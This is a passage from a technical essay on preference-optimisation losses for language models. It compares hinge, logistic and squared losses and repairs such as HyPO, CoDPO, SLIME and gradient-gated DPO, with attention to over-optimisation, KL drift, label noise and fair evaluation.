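For their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained models from Pythia, an open family of language models, to summarise Reddit posts. They combined three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) with three losses and seven values of $\beta$, for a total of 63 settings. They first trained every model on example summaries, then trained it for one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, or roughly 720 updates.

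All three losses used the same margin $z$ relative to the reference model and differed only in the function applied to it. The loss the researchers call SLiC is the plain hinge, without SLiC-HF's likelihood term. The experiments therefore test the cutoff more cleanly than a comparison of complete methods would.

GPT-4 compared each policy's summary with the dataset's summary for 256 held-out posts. The researchers randomised the order of the two summaries because language-model judges can favour one position. They measured each run at the end and at four earlier checkpoints, and plotted the win rate against the square root of the KL divergence.

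With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small $\beta$ peaked a quarter of the way through the data, and their KL divergence kept growing as quality fell. The hinge and logistic losses performed similarly. At the same $\beta$, policies trained with the squared loss generally ended at a lower KL divergence, and they over-optimised less.

Model size mattered under all three losses. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference model at a given $\beta$, had the lowest win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest models over-optimised less, and with the squared loss they did so little or not at all.

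The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these runs, with the win rate in place of the gold reward. Its error was about half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence did about as well as the formula. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as the divergence grows than they are for that particular formula.

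If the hinge had removed the hump, the effect would have been obvious, but the test could easily miss a small benefit. Each setting had a single run, and a win rate near 50% over 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The difference between two runs has a standard error of about 4.4 points if their errors are independent. An advantage of 2 or 3 points, about what Wu and colleagues gained by adding a cutoff to DPO, could therefore go unnoticed.

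Longer summaries explain only part of the decline. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the 2.8-billion-parameter runs with a penalty on length. Win rates corrected for length improved, but the policies still over-optimised, possibly more than before. The length of a policy's summaries predicted their log ratios to the reference model most accurately for the smallest models and for runs with a small KL budget. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference model and still rely heavily on length.

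### How the shape of a loss restrains the policy

The same $\beta$ does not mean the same restraint under different losses. Tang and colleagues show why by approximating a loss $g(z)$ near the start of training, where every margin is close to zero:

$$g(z) \approx g(0) + g'(0)\,z + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(0)\,z^2.$$

The slope $g'(0)$ is negative, so the middle term rewards a wider margin. The last term penalises any departure from zero, which keeps the policy near the reference model. The ratio $|g''(0)/g'(0)|$ measures the strength of this penalty relative to the reward. It is 1 for the squared loss and 1/2 for the logistic loss, so DPO with $\beta = 0.2$ initially behaves like IPO with $\beta = 0.1$. The hinge loss is linear near zero, so its ratio is 0. Its only restraint is the corner at $z = 1$, which this approximation leaves out.

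Further from the starting point, the tail of the loss (its shape at large margins) matters most. Tang and colleagues also tested a truncated squared loss, $(\max(0,\, 1 - z))^2$, which skips satisfied pairs as the hinge does, but its gradient shrinks to zero as a pair approaches the target.

The experiments compared six losses on a summarisation task. A preference model with 11 billion parameters served as the gold judge and relabelled the training pairs. Much smaller policies then trained for 20,000 steps at values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100. Every 2,000 steps, the gold judge compared their summaries with those of a fixed policy trained against the same judge.

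| Loss | Restraint near the start | Beyond the target | KL divergence at the same large $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/2 | keeps pushing, more and more weakly | highest |
| Hinge | 0 | stops | in between |
| Truncated squared | 1 | stops | lowest |
| Squared | 1 | pulls back | lowest |

The other two losses, exponential and Savage, behaved much like the logistic loss. At small values of $\beta$, the KL divergence hardly depended on the choice of loss.

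The truncated and full squared losses kept the policy about equally close to the reference model, so pulling back margins that had passed the target seems to have done little to limit drift. The hinge loss skips the same pairs as the truncated loss, but the policy drifted further with it. The squared losses' gradient shrinks as the margin approaches the target, and this may therefore have restrained the policy more than skipping satisfied pairs did.

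All six losses produced a hump, with similar peaks at about the same KL divergence. The peak came with $\beta$ near 1 for the two squared losses and mostly near 10 for the others. In a second test, which used the original human labels and the language model PaLM 2 as judge, every loss did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again similar. The best $\beta$ depends on the data and the training set-up as well as on the loss.

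Given these results, the squared loss's advantage in the Pythia experiments may only reflect its stronger restraint at a given $\beta$. That restraint would produce a lower KL divergence even if the win rate followed the same curve as DPO's. The largest models trained with it may have shown no decline because they never moved past the peak. A real advantage would be a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, which Tang and colleagues did not find. However, their policies were much smaller than the largest Pythia model, so their results don't rule out an advantage at that size.

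### Why the hinge made so little difference

One possible reason is that few pairs reached the cutoff. To reach it, the winner's log ratio must exceed the loser's by $1/\beta$ nats, so lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the cutoff from 10 nats to 100. The table shows each loss's gradient weight at a lead of 20 nats, as a percentage of its weight at the start. Like Adam, the RMSProp optimiser used for the Pythia runs largely cancels constant factors in the gradient, so these percentages matter more than the raw weights.

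| $\beta$ | Implicit margin $z$ | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 54% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 24% | 0 | −100% |

At $\beta = 0.01$, all three losses are nearly linear over the range the margins cover, so training keeps widening the average gap between winners and losers until the run ends. This matches the finding that the choice of loss hardly affected the KL divergence when $\beta$ was small. Runs with small $\beta$ also over-optimise the most.

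Counting the pairs beyond the cutoff would be a direct check, but neither Rafailov and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report that share. Wu and colleagues measured 58% late in a RePO run, but they used a per-token margin without a reference model, so their figure does not apply to the other two groups' experiments.

*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* provides the nearest evidence. It reports training a half-billion-parameter model with APO-hinge-zero, a loss that applies a hinge to each response separately. At $\beta = 0.1$, few log ratios passed the target even late in training, and the hinge behaved much like the logistic loss. At $\beta = 1$ or above, so many responses passed the target after a few steps that learning stalled. The paper gives no percentages.

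Their hinge is also unusually hard to satisfy, because the winner's own log-probability has to rise by at least 10 nats and preference training often lowers it. Taken literally, their formula multiplies by $\beta$ twice, which would put the target at 100 nats. The observation therefore only loosely supports the explanation for the hinge in the Pythia runs.

With a large $\beta$, pairs reach the target after a small change, and the hinge loss then stops updating on them. But a run with a large $\beta$ stays close to the reference model under any of the losses. The cutoff therefore changes where the run stops on the curve without raising it, as the KL penalty did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. A developer could reach a similar point with the logistic loss by choosing another $\beta$ or stopping earlier.

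Controlling the margins of the training pairs also controls the KL divergence, but only loosely. Tang and colleagues prove that a small step to reduce half the squared gap between two log ratios also reduces the KL divergence if both responses come from the current policy, but preference datasets contain responses from other or earlier models. In the summarisation runs, the two quantities moved together while the policy was near the reference model, but the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30 nats as the squared term went from about 0.03 to 3. The link weakened further from the reference model.

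Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show that when the responses come from the reference model, the gradient of the squared term contains an extra part that lowers the likelihood of both winning and losing responses. This part grows with the distance between the policy and the reference model. The squared term, which is meant to hold the policy in place, can therefore push probability towards responses outside the data.

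Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by a weight, $e^{\rho(y_w) + \rho(y_l)}$, capped to keep rare large values from destabilising training. In the invented example from the beginning, the log ratios were 4 and −4 in one run and −4 and −12 in the other, so the weight is 1 in the first and about one ten-millionth in the second. A hinge treats the two alike, because $z = 0.8$ in both. The weight nearly removes a pair once both of its responses have become unlikely, whether or not its margin is large enough. Nguyen and colleagues report that this reduces over-optimisation in DPO and IPO, especially when regularisation is weak. They did not test it with a hinge.

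Rafailov and colleagues suggest another mechanism that a cutoff would not address. They treat a policy's raw score for each possible next token, multiplied by $\beta$, as the value of choosing that token. The value of a partly written response then depends on all possible next tokens, including those that appear in no training response. As $\beta$ shrinks, the response's value approaches that of the highest-scoring token, so one overrated token can determine it. This mechanism would fit the steeper decline at small $\beta$, but they did not test it separately.

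### Comparisons at a single coefficient

Other studies compare the losses at one value of $\beta$ and report only the resulting quality. Liu and colleagues did this with a 770-million-parameter policy on summaries and helpful dialogue. Their three sources of preference pairs included existing human comparisons and samples from the starting model labelled by a reward model.

The third source was rejection sampling, which approximates sampling from the best KL-regularised policy. The researchers drew 64 responses from the starting model and accepted each with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response one point below the best has a 13.5% chance of being accepted in a given round. They then paired the accepted responses and labelled the pairs with the reward model.

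The table gives the share of responses that PaLM 2 preferred to a reference text.

| Task and source of pairs | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge, relative to the reference model | Hinge, no reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human comparisons | 67.7% | 66.6% | 60.5% |
| Summaries, starting model | 69.0% | 68.5% | 67.3% |
| Summaries, rejection sampling | 71.9% | 70.8% | 69.3% |
| Dialogue, human comparisons | 24.0% | 22.9% | 15.7% |
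| Dialogue, starting model | 39.6% | 36.0% | 30.7% |
| Dialogue, rejection sampling | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.6% |

The logistic loss beat the hinge with a reference model in all six rows, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. Human raters did not confirm this lead. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored policies trained on rejection-sampled pairs higher with the logistic loss on summaries (4.02 against 3.97 for the hinge), but lower on dialogue (3.37 against 3.60). However, the raters compared sources of pairs within one loss, so they never saw the two losses side by side. The source of the pairs mattered far more than the loss in dialogue, where moving from human comparisons to the starting model's samples raised DPO's win rate by 15.6 points.

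The results for the hinge loss without a reference model show how a compromised judge can reverse a ranking. On summaries, the reward model that labelled the sampled pairs gave this loss the highest win rate of the three, whichever source of pairs was used for training, but PaLM 2 ranked it last each time. A larger "gold" reward model also ranked it first, but that model was trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller one and may have made the same mistakes.

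These results cannot show whether a hinge limits drift. Liu and colleagues fixed the coefficient at 0.05 for every loss and did not report KL divergence alongside the win rates. They also chose each run's checkpoint by its win rate under the smaller reward model. If that win rate kept rising after true quality had peaked, the chosen checkpoint would already be over-optimised.

The experiments with the half-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, look more favourable to the hinge loss. The model was trained for three passes through the data. A version of GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers to 805 prompts from the first AlpacaEval benchmark with those of an older OpenAI model.

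| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| DPO with a hinge | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| APO-zero | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| logistic loss with a cutoff and softened labels | 31.1% | 13.9% |

APO-zero trains the model to raise the winner's likelihood and lower the loser's, each measured separately against the reference model. Replacing its logistic functions with hinges raised both win rates, by 2.0 and 1.4 points, but each result has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so chance could easily explain these gains. DPO with a hinge did no better than the untrained model when the comparison controlled for length.

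The researchers propose that the hinge reduces the incentive to write long answers. They argue that pairs with a longer winner are easy, so these pairs reach the target early and training concentrates on the others. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their observation that few log ratios passed the target at $\beta = 0.1$, the value they used for APO-hinge-zero. They did not measure which pairs became inactive and list it as future work.

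The loss in the last row of the table also stops training on a pair once its logistic loss is small enough. The model trained with it scored below the starting model on both measures, possibly because the cutoff acted too soon. The researchers suspect that a very small model needs the easy pairs to learn basic patterns. However, they did little tuning, so a poorly chosen threshold could explain the result just as well.

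### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing two losses at the same $\beta$ can favour either one. Suppose that both follow the curve used earlier for reinforcement learning, with $\alpha = 1$ and a decline coefficient of 0.4, so neither is better at any given KL divergence. Loss X restrains the policy more strongly than loss Y:

| Setting | Loss X | Loss Y |
|---|---|---|
| small $\beta$ | 20 nats, gold reward 1.79 | 60 nats, gold reward 1.40 |
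| large $\beta$ | 5 nats, gold reward 1.52 | 20 nats, gold reward 1.79 |

Researchers who tested only the small $\beta$ would conclude that X prevents over-optimisation, while those who tested only the large $\beta$ would prefer Y. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence, or plotting the whole curve, avoids this mistake. Tuning $\beta$ separately for each loss allows a fair comparison of the best results, but it can hide a difference in how quickly quality falls after the peak.

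The judge should also be independent of the labels. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as judge, so a policy can score higher by learning preferences that the labeller and judge share. Simulations instead use one judge both to label the data and to define true quality. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), a framework that covers DPO, IPO and SimPO, includes a synthetic test of this kind. Such a test can isolate the effect of drift, but it cannot detect bias in the judge. In Tang and colleagues' simulation, the gold judge had labelled every pair, so disagreement between the labels and the judge cannot explain the eventual decline.

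The comparison also has to control for length, because training tends to lengthen answers and many judges reward longer ones. The Pythia results show that this control is needed even when KL divergence is low.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, come closest to meeting all these conditions, but they did not include a hinge loss. They tested at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method, on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and plotted quality against KL divergence. After tuning, no method, including IPO, clearly beat DPO. Whether a loss ranks the two responses against each other or scores them separately mattered more than other details of its formula. APO-zero, the basis of APO-hinge-zero, scores them separately.

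| Study | Equal KL or full curve | $\beta$ tuned for each loss | Judge independent of the labels | Length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | yes | yes, seven values | yes | only in a separate test |
| Tang and colleagues, gold judge | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tang and colleagues, PaLM 2 judge | no | yes | yes | no |
| Liu and colleagues | no | no | yes for PaLM 2, no for the gold reward model | no |
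| *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* | no | no | source of the labels not stated | yes |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | yes | yes | on summaries, not on chat | on chat, not on summaries |

The two studies that plot full curves for a hinge loss found no clear advantage over the logistic loss. The small gains in the tests on half-billion-parameter models come from the study with the least tuning.

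### Later tests and open recipes

Later work has reproduced DPO's over-optimisation on newer models more often than it has reproduced the comparison of losses. Rafailov and colleagues added runs with Gemma 2 2B on a dialogue dataset, and both DPO and the hinge loss again over-optimised. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the hump in performance as a common finding and compares DPO with other ways of controlling the KL penalty. On the same kind of dialogue data, its method reached a better peak than DPO across four values of $\beta$.

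*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports a sharper decline in Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained to summarise Reddit posts for four passes through the data. By the second pass, DPO's win rate against the starting model had fallen well below 50%, so training had made the summaries worse. A variant that measures distance from the reference model differently avoided this drop. It also beat DPO in head-to-head comparisons after two or more passes, with error bars from ten runs. Pairs repeat from the second pass onward, so overfitting may have contributed to the decline.

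These tests don't settle how a hinge loss behaves on larger recent models. Gorbatovski et al. and Nguyen et al. tested IPO but no hinge loss, and the Gemma runs with a hinge loss were at only 2 billion parameters.

Developers of open models have mostly chosen DPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. It describes SLiC-HF as the first modern method of this kind but says it did not catch on, for reasons that are hard to separate. DPO spread only after developers found suitable data and settings, especially surprisingly low learning rates, which also slow drift. The listed models all date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show which losses and safeguards the open recipes of 2025 and 2026 use.

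## When skipping fails to limit drift

A hinge loss determines when training on a pair stops, but it doesn't limit the drift caused by pairs that remain active. In some datasets, those pairs have wrong labels, or their winner is worse in a way the label doesn't reflect. Training on a pair can also stop too early, while the model still prefers the loser, or too late, after the winner has lost much of its probability. Researchers have proposed fixes for most of these failures, but several of them train harder on some pairs, which can add to the drift that skipping is meant to limit.

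### Wrong labels among the active pairs

Suppose 100 pairs in a dataset of 1,000 have the wrong response marked as the winner. Training satisfies 80% of the 900 correct pairs but none of the mislabelled ones, because they contradict the general pattern in the data. Skipping the satisfied pairs leaves 280 active, and the 100 mislabelled pairs now make up 36% of the training data instead of 10%.

DPO has nearly the same problem, because its logistic loss also gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order from the label. The table shows the gradient weight per pair for each of the three groups, using invented margins.

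| Group | Pairs | Implicit margin $z$ | Logistic | Hinge | Truncated squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, satisfied | 720 | 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, still short | 180 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| Mislabelled | 100 | −1 | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong labels' share of the total weight | | | 32% | 36% | 69% |

The truncated squared loss does worst because the weight it gives a pair keeps growing as the pair's margin falls further below the target. Under the hinge loss, the 720 satisfied pairs contribute no gradient to counter the wrong labels unless those labels pull the pairs' margins back below the target.

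In experiments with four models on UltraFeedback, *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that training on difficult examples lowered the win rate by 9.4%. An example counted as difficult if its loss was high when it was held out from training. A hinge loss concentrates on pairs that stay difficult, so it could lower the win rate further. But a high loss can come from a wrong label or from a correct comparison that the model cannot yet learn, so the 9.4% drop does not measure the effect of label noise alone.

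In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, Selective DPO, which discards high-loss pairs, reduced general ability almost as much as training on every pair did.

Another approach corrects the loss for an assumed error rate $\varepsilon$. In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed rDPO, which replaces the loss $\ell(z)$ with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

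Averaged over correct and reversed labels, this equals the loss that clean labels would give. Applying the same correction to a hinge loss would undo the skipping. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a pair above the target still has a weight of $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$, and a mislabelled pair with a margin below −1 has a weight of $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$. Once the policy has satisfied all 900 correct pairs, their total weight is 112.5, which exactly balances that of the 100 mislabelled pairs.

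The correct pairs therefore have to keep contributing updates to cancel the errors. These updates cancel errors only in features that correct and mislabelled pairs share. They also push any feature unique to one correct pair without limit, which a hinge loss is meant to prevent. A developer who expects many wrong labels may do better to have people relabel a sample of the active pairs.

### Pairs that count as satisfied while the loser leads

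A margin relative to the reference model can reach its target while the policy still prefers the loser. Suppose the reference model puts the winner's log-probability 5 nats below the loser's, and training has narrowed the gap to 3 nats. The loser is still about 20 times as likely as the winner, but with $\beta = 1$ the implicit margin is 2. A hinge loss skips the pair, and DPO's weight on it has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

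Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. They computed the reference gap for every training pair in UltraFeedback under three versions of Llama 3 8B. Even the version already trained on preferences with SimPO favoured the loser in about 45% of pairs. Premature satisfaction can happen on these pairs, but the percentage doesn't measure how often it does. The gaps also use total log-probabilities, so some of these winners may trail only because they are longer.

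The coefficient $\beta$ determines how serious the problem is. With $\beta = 0.1$, a hinge stops after a gain of 10 nats, so it can leave the loser ahead only if the reference deficit exceeded 10 nats. With $\beta = 0.01$, the deficit must exceed 100 nats.

The proposed repair, HyPO, replaces the reference gap $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ in the DPO loss with $\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so a reference model that favours the loser counts as neutral. Yuan and colleagues use this with the logistic loss. The table shows what the same change would do to a hinge loss with $\beta = 1$. Every gap is the winner's log-probability minus the loser's.

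| Reference gap | Usual hinge stops at | Hinge with HyPO's change stops at | Distance moved, usual | Distance moved, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −4 | 1 | 1 nat | 6 nats |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 nat | 1 nat |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 nat | 1 nat |

The change corrects a hinge that stops too soon, but it also increases drift. On the pair with a deficit of 5, it produces the right order and moves the policy six times as far.

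Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and with the basic version of HyPO, using identical settings. The winner had the higher log-probability in 55.9% of held-out pairs with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.3% for DPO, 26.1% for DPO with an added supervised loss on the winners, and 28.8% for HyPO.

Premature satisfaction may explain only part of this gain. The comparison used $\beta = 0.01$, and at that setting DPO's weight on the pair with gaps of −5 and −3 is still 0.495, so training has hardly slowed. HyPO also gives misranked pairs more weight from the first step, which may account for much of the improvement. If the reference deficit is 50 nats, for example, the starting weight is 0.62 instead of 0.5.

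The full method achieved an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but it also adds a stronger reference model and an extra margin of 10 nats. In the ablation, removing the stronger reference model lowered performance by about 4 points, and removing the extra margin lowered it by 1.5.

The full method also shows signs of a trade-off. It had the best average over six benchmarks of general ability in three of four settings, but it scored below DPO on GSM8K in three of the four. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, the GSM8K score was 74.8% before preference training, 73.5% after DPO and 70.3% after HyPO.

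HyPO can also make wrong labels more harmful. If a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the recorded loser, HyPO discards that preference and trains harder on the wrong label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Winners that are worse on another measure

A label can reflect a judge's preference and still reward something undesirable, such as needless length. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) study pairs whose responses are also scored separately for length, correctness or safety. They call a pair a conflict pair if the winner scores worse than the loser on this measure, and a matching pair otherwise.

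The "constraint drift" in their study is the change in an average cost, such as response length or the probability of a wrong answer, rather than a KL divergence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and varied the average weight on conflict pairs from 0, which removes them, to 1, which is plain DPO. ARC is a set of science questions, and Math-Calc is a set of GSM8K problems with labels that favour answers with more calculation. The first two columns of results give the change in response length in characters, and the others give the change in the probability of a wrong answer in percentage points.

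| Average weight on conflict pairs | HelpSteer2 (chat) | TL;DR (summaries) | GSM8K | ARC | Math-Calc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −46 | −5.1 | −13.8 | −11.6 | −13.6 |
| 0.3 | −30 | −0.6 | +1.6 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| 0.5 | −15 | +0.3 | +2.9 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | −5 | +0.7 | +4.1 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| 1 | +20 | +1.0 | +5.9 | +1.9 | +2.6 |

Conflict pairs made up 56% to 71% of each of these datasets. They made up only 2.5% of a sixth dataset, about safety, and there the cost hardly changed at any weight.

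Removing every conflict pair stops the rise in cost but also removes most of what DPO learns. Liu and Yan measured learning by the probability that the policy would choose the winner if it had to give one of a pair's two responses. Without conflict pairs, DPO kept only 7% of its gain in this probability on GSM8K, 31% on HelpSteer2, 37% on ARC and 41% on Math-Calc. On TL;DR, the probability fell below its starting value.

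Part of the pattern follows from how they measured cost. If $q$ is the winner's probability within the pair, the expected cost is

$$q\,c(y_w) + (1-q)\,c(y_l),$$

where $c$ is the cost of a response. Learning the label of a conflict pair raises $q$, so it must raise this quantity. The experiment adds the size of the effect and the weight at which matching pairs cancel it. It says nothing about responses outside the data, where much of DPO's drift takes place.

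Liu and Yan estimate the cancelling weight before training by dividing the total cost reduction available from matching pairs by the total cost increase from conflict pairs. On GSM8K, 71% of pairs are conflicts and the cost gaps are about equal, so the ratio is roughly $0.29/0.71 \approx 0.41$. The measured drift changed sign at a weight of about 0.27, so the estimate correctly predicted that plain DPO would raise the cost but overstated how much weight conflict pairs could keep.

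Skipping satisfied pairs can increase the net push towards higher cost if more matching pairs than conflict pairs reach their targets. Suppose 57 conflict pairs push towards higher cost and 43 matching pairs push towards lower cost, with equal cost gaps and weights. The net push towards higher cost is 14 units. If 30 matching pairs and 10 conflict pairs reach their targets and are skipped, 13 matching pairs and 47 conflict pairs stay active, and the net push grows to 34 units. The net push would shrink if conflict pairs reached their targets first.

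One measurement suggests that matching pairs may become satisfied sooner than conflict pairs. Liu and Yan recalculated the ratio during a DPO run on HelpSteer2, using each pair's actual gradient weight, and it fell from 0.71 to 0.60. The matching pairs' weights had therefore shrunk faster than the conflict pairs', after allowing for the size of the cost gaps. The paper does not compare active and satisfied pairs under a hinge, so active pairs could still cause most of the drift, but nobody has shown that they do.

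By the end of the same run, $\sigma(z)$ had reached 0.946. If this is the average over all pairs, at most about a fifth of them could still have been below a hinge target of 1, where $\sigma(z)$ is 0.73. A hinge would have skipped most of the dataset by then. It could have prevented some of the later drift, but not the drift that conflict pairs caused before reaching the target.

The repair, CoDPO, gives severe conflict pairs almost no weight and leaves mild ones nearly unchanged, so that the average weight equals the estimated ratio. It also adds $\lambda\,(c(y_w) - c(y_l))$ to the difference in log ratios and strengthens this shift if the cost rises during training. Liu and Yan tested CoDPO with DPO's logistic loss. With a hinge loss, the shift would make a conflict pair count as satisfied sooner and a matching pair later.

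CoDPO reduced the increase in length on HelpSteer2 from 59 characters to 18.7, and the increase in wrong answers on GSM8K from 12.9 points to 8.2. The reductions on ARC and Math-Calc were below one point. However, the plain DPO baseline is uncertain. In the experiment that varied the weights, plain DPO added only 20 characters on HelpSteer2 and 5.9 points on GSM8K, although the winner's probability within the pair was the same. Compared with those figures, CoDPO would barely improve on HelpSteer2 and would do worse on GSM8K.

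A language-model judge compared CoDPO's and plain DPO's answers to HelpSteer2 prompts. It preferred CoDPO's answer in 14.1% of comparisons and DPO's in 10.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

### Likelihoods that fall before the target

Likelihood displacement can happen before a pair reaches the target, so skipping the pair at that point can be too late to prevent it. Two fixes published in 2026 act directly on the likelihoods.

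Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a hinge with two other terms and use no reference model. An anchor raises the winner's likelihood throughout training. A floor penalises the policy when tokens in the loser become too improbable. For a token with probability $p$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\big(\log(1 + e^{-\log p - 1.25})\big)^{2.5}.$$

Before scaling, the penalty is about 0.04 for a token at 90%, 0.4 at 29% and 21 at 1%. The policy can therefore make the rejected response less likely, but the penalty becomes large as the probabilities of its tokens approach zero.

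SLIME's hinge stops when the winner's average log-probability per token exceeds the loser's by 1.5, a high target that is almost four times the 0.4 Wu and colleagues used for RePO. The anchor and the floor still apply beyond that margin, so SLIME never skips a pair completely.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the MT-Bench score out of 10, then the Arena-Hard score in percent.

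| Model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.56 / 7.5 | 4.92 / 11.1 | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.49 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 / 32.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.93 / 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.71 / 7.6 | 5.15 / 11.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

SLIME scored best in five of the six comparisons, though its lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was within the margin of error for Qwen3 and small for Gemma. DPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with Llama. Each method used one fixed setting for all three models, so SimPO's collapse to 0.7% may be due to a poorly chosen setting.

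The anchor contributed more than the hinge to SLIME's MT-Bench score on Gemma. Removing the anchor lowered the score from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing the floor lowered it to 5.74 and removing the hinge lowered it to 5.90. These scores fit the claim that SLIME protects useful responses, but Afanasyev and Iov do not report how the likelihoods of the winning responses changed.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, did measure likelihoods. Their method weakens the push against a loser once its tokens are already improbable. The gate is

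$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the loser's token probabilities. It is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $s = 0.02$. The loss multiplies the loser's log ratio by $g$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - g\,\rho(y_l)]\big).$$

Training treats $g$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the policy gains nothing by changing the gate itself.

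Suppose a pair has log ratios of −4 for the winner and −12 for the loser, with $\beta = 0.1$, and the loser's tokens have a geometric mean probability of 2%. Under DPO, the margin is 0.8 and both responses get a weight of 0.31. With the gate, the margin falls to about −0.38, the winner's weight rises to 0.59, and the loser's weight falls to about 0.01. The gate has moved the pair from close to its target to far from it, and most of the remaining update goes into restoring the winner's probability.

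Mouiche and Bahi also tracked responses unrelated to the preference pair in tests with Pythia-410M on dialogue data. The table gives the change in log-likelihood relative to the model before preference training, and the change in the gap between the winning and losing responses.

| Method | Gap | Winner | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
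| DPO with the gate | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| DPO with a gate based on the least likely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

IPO's finite target prevented most of the winner's fall, which is encouraging for methods that stop at a target. But IPO also pulls margins back down, and Mouiche and Bahi did not test a hinge, so we can't infer from this result how a hinge would perform. At the same gap, the gate protected unrelated responses better than IPO did.

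DPO lowered the log-likelihood of preferred responses much less for some models than for others. On the same dialogue data, it fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. With the gate, the log-likelihood of preferred responses rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Training ran for five or six passes through the data, which leaves more time for likelihoods to fall than the single pass common elsewhere.

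Higher likelihoods do not necessarily mean better answers. Language-model judges preferred answers from the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts. The gate also depends on a threshold whose best value varies with the model and the dataset.

### Satisfied by the label but wrong in fact

A hinge loss measures agreement with the label. If the labeller consistently prefers a bad feature, the policy can satisfy every pair and reach zero loss while its answers get worse.

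In the ARC data that Liu and Yan used, a reward model chose the winner of each pair, and in 58% of pairs it chose an incorrect answer. Their ratio for this dataset is 0.72, about what we would expect if nearly every pair contained one right and one wrong answer. If so, the reward model did worse than chance, and the fine-tuned model would have to prefer the wrong answer in most pairs to satisfy them all.

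Consistent errors are harder to notice than random ones. A random wrong label contradicts the pattern in other pairs, so its pair tends to stay active, and a developer who inspects active pairs can find it. The policy learns a consistent error from many pairs at once and quickly reaches the target on them, so they are skipped, and the high share of skipped pairs looks like success.

On GSM8K, the starting model was more reliable than the labels. The labels favoured detailed explanations, and 71% of winners had the wrong answer. Before training, the policy gave these winners an average probability of 35% within the pair, and DPO raised this to 45%. HyPO would do more damage because it trains hardest on pairs where the reference model disagrees with the label.

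Changing the target cannot correct a faulty label. A low target limits how much the policy learns from faulty labels, but it also limits how much it learns from good pairs. The developer needs information from outside the preference data, such as a checkable answer, a fresh human judgement or a second measure of quality. CoDPO uses a second measure of quality, but the developer must first know which fault to look for.

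### New pairs in every round

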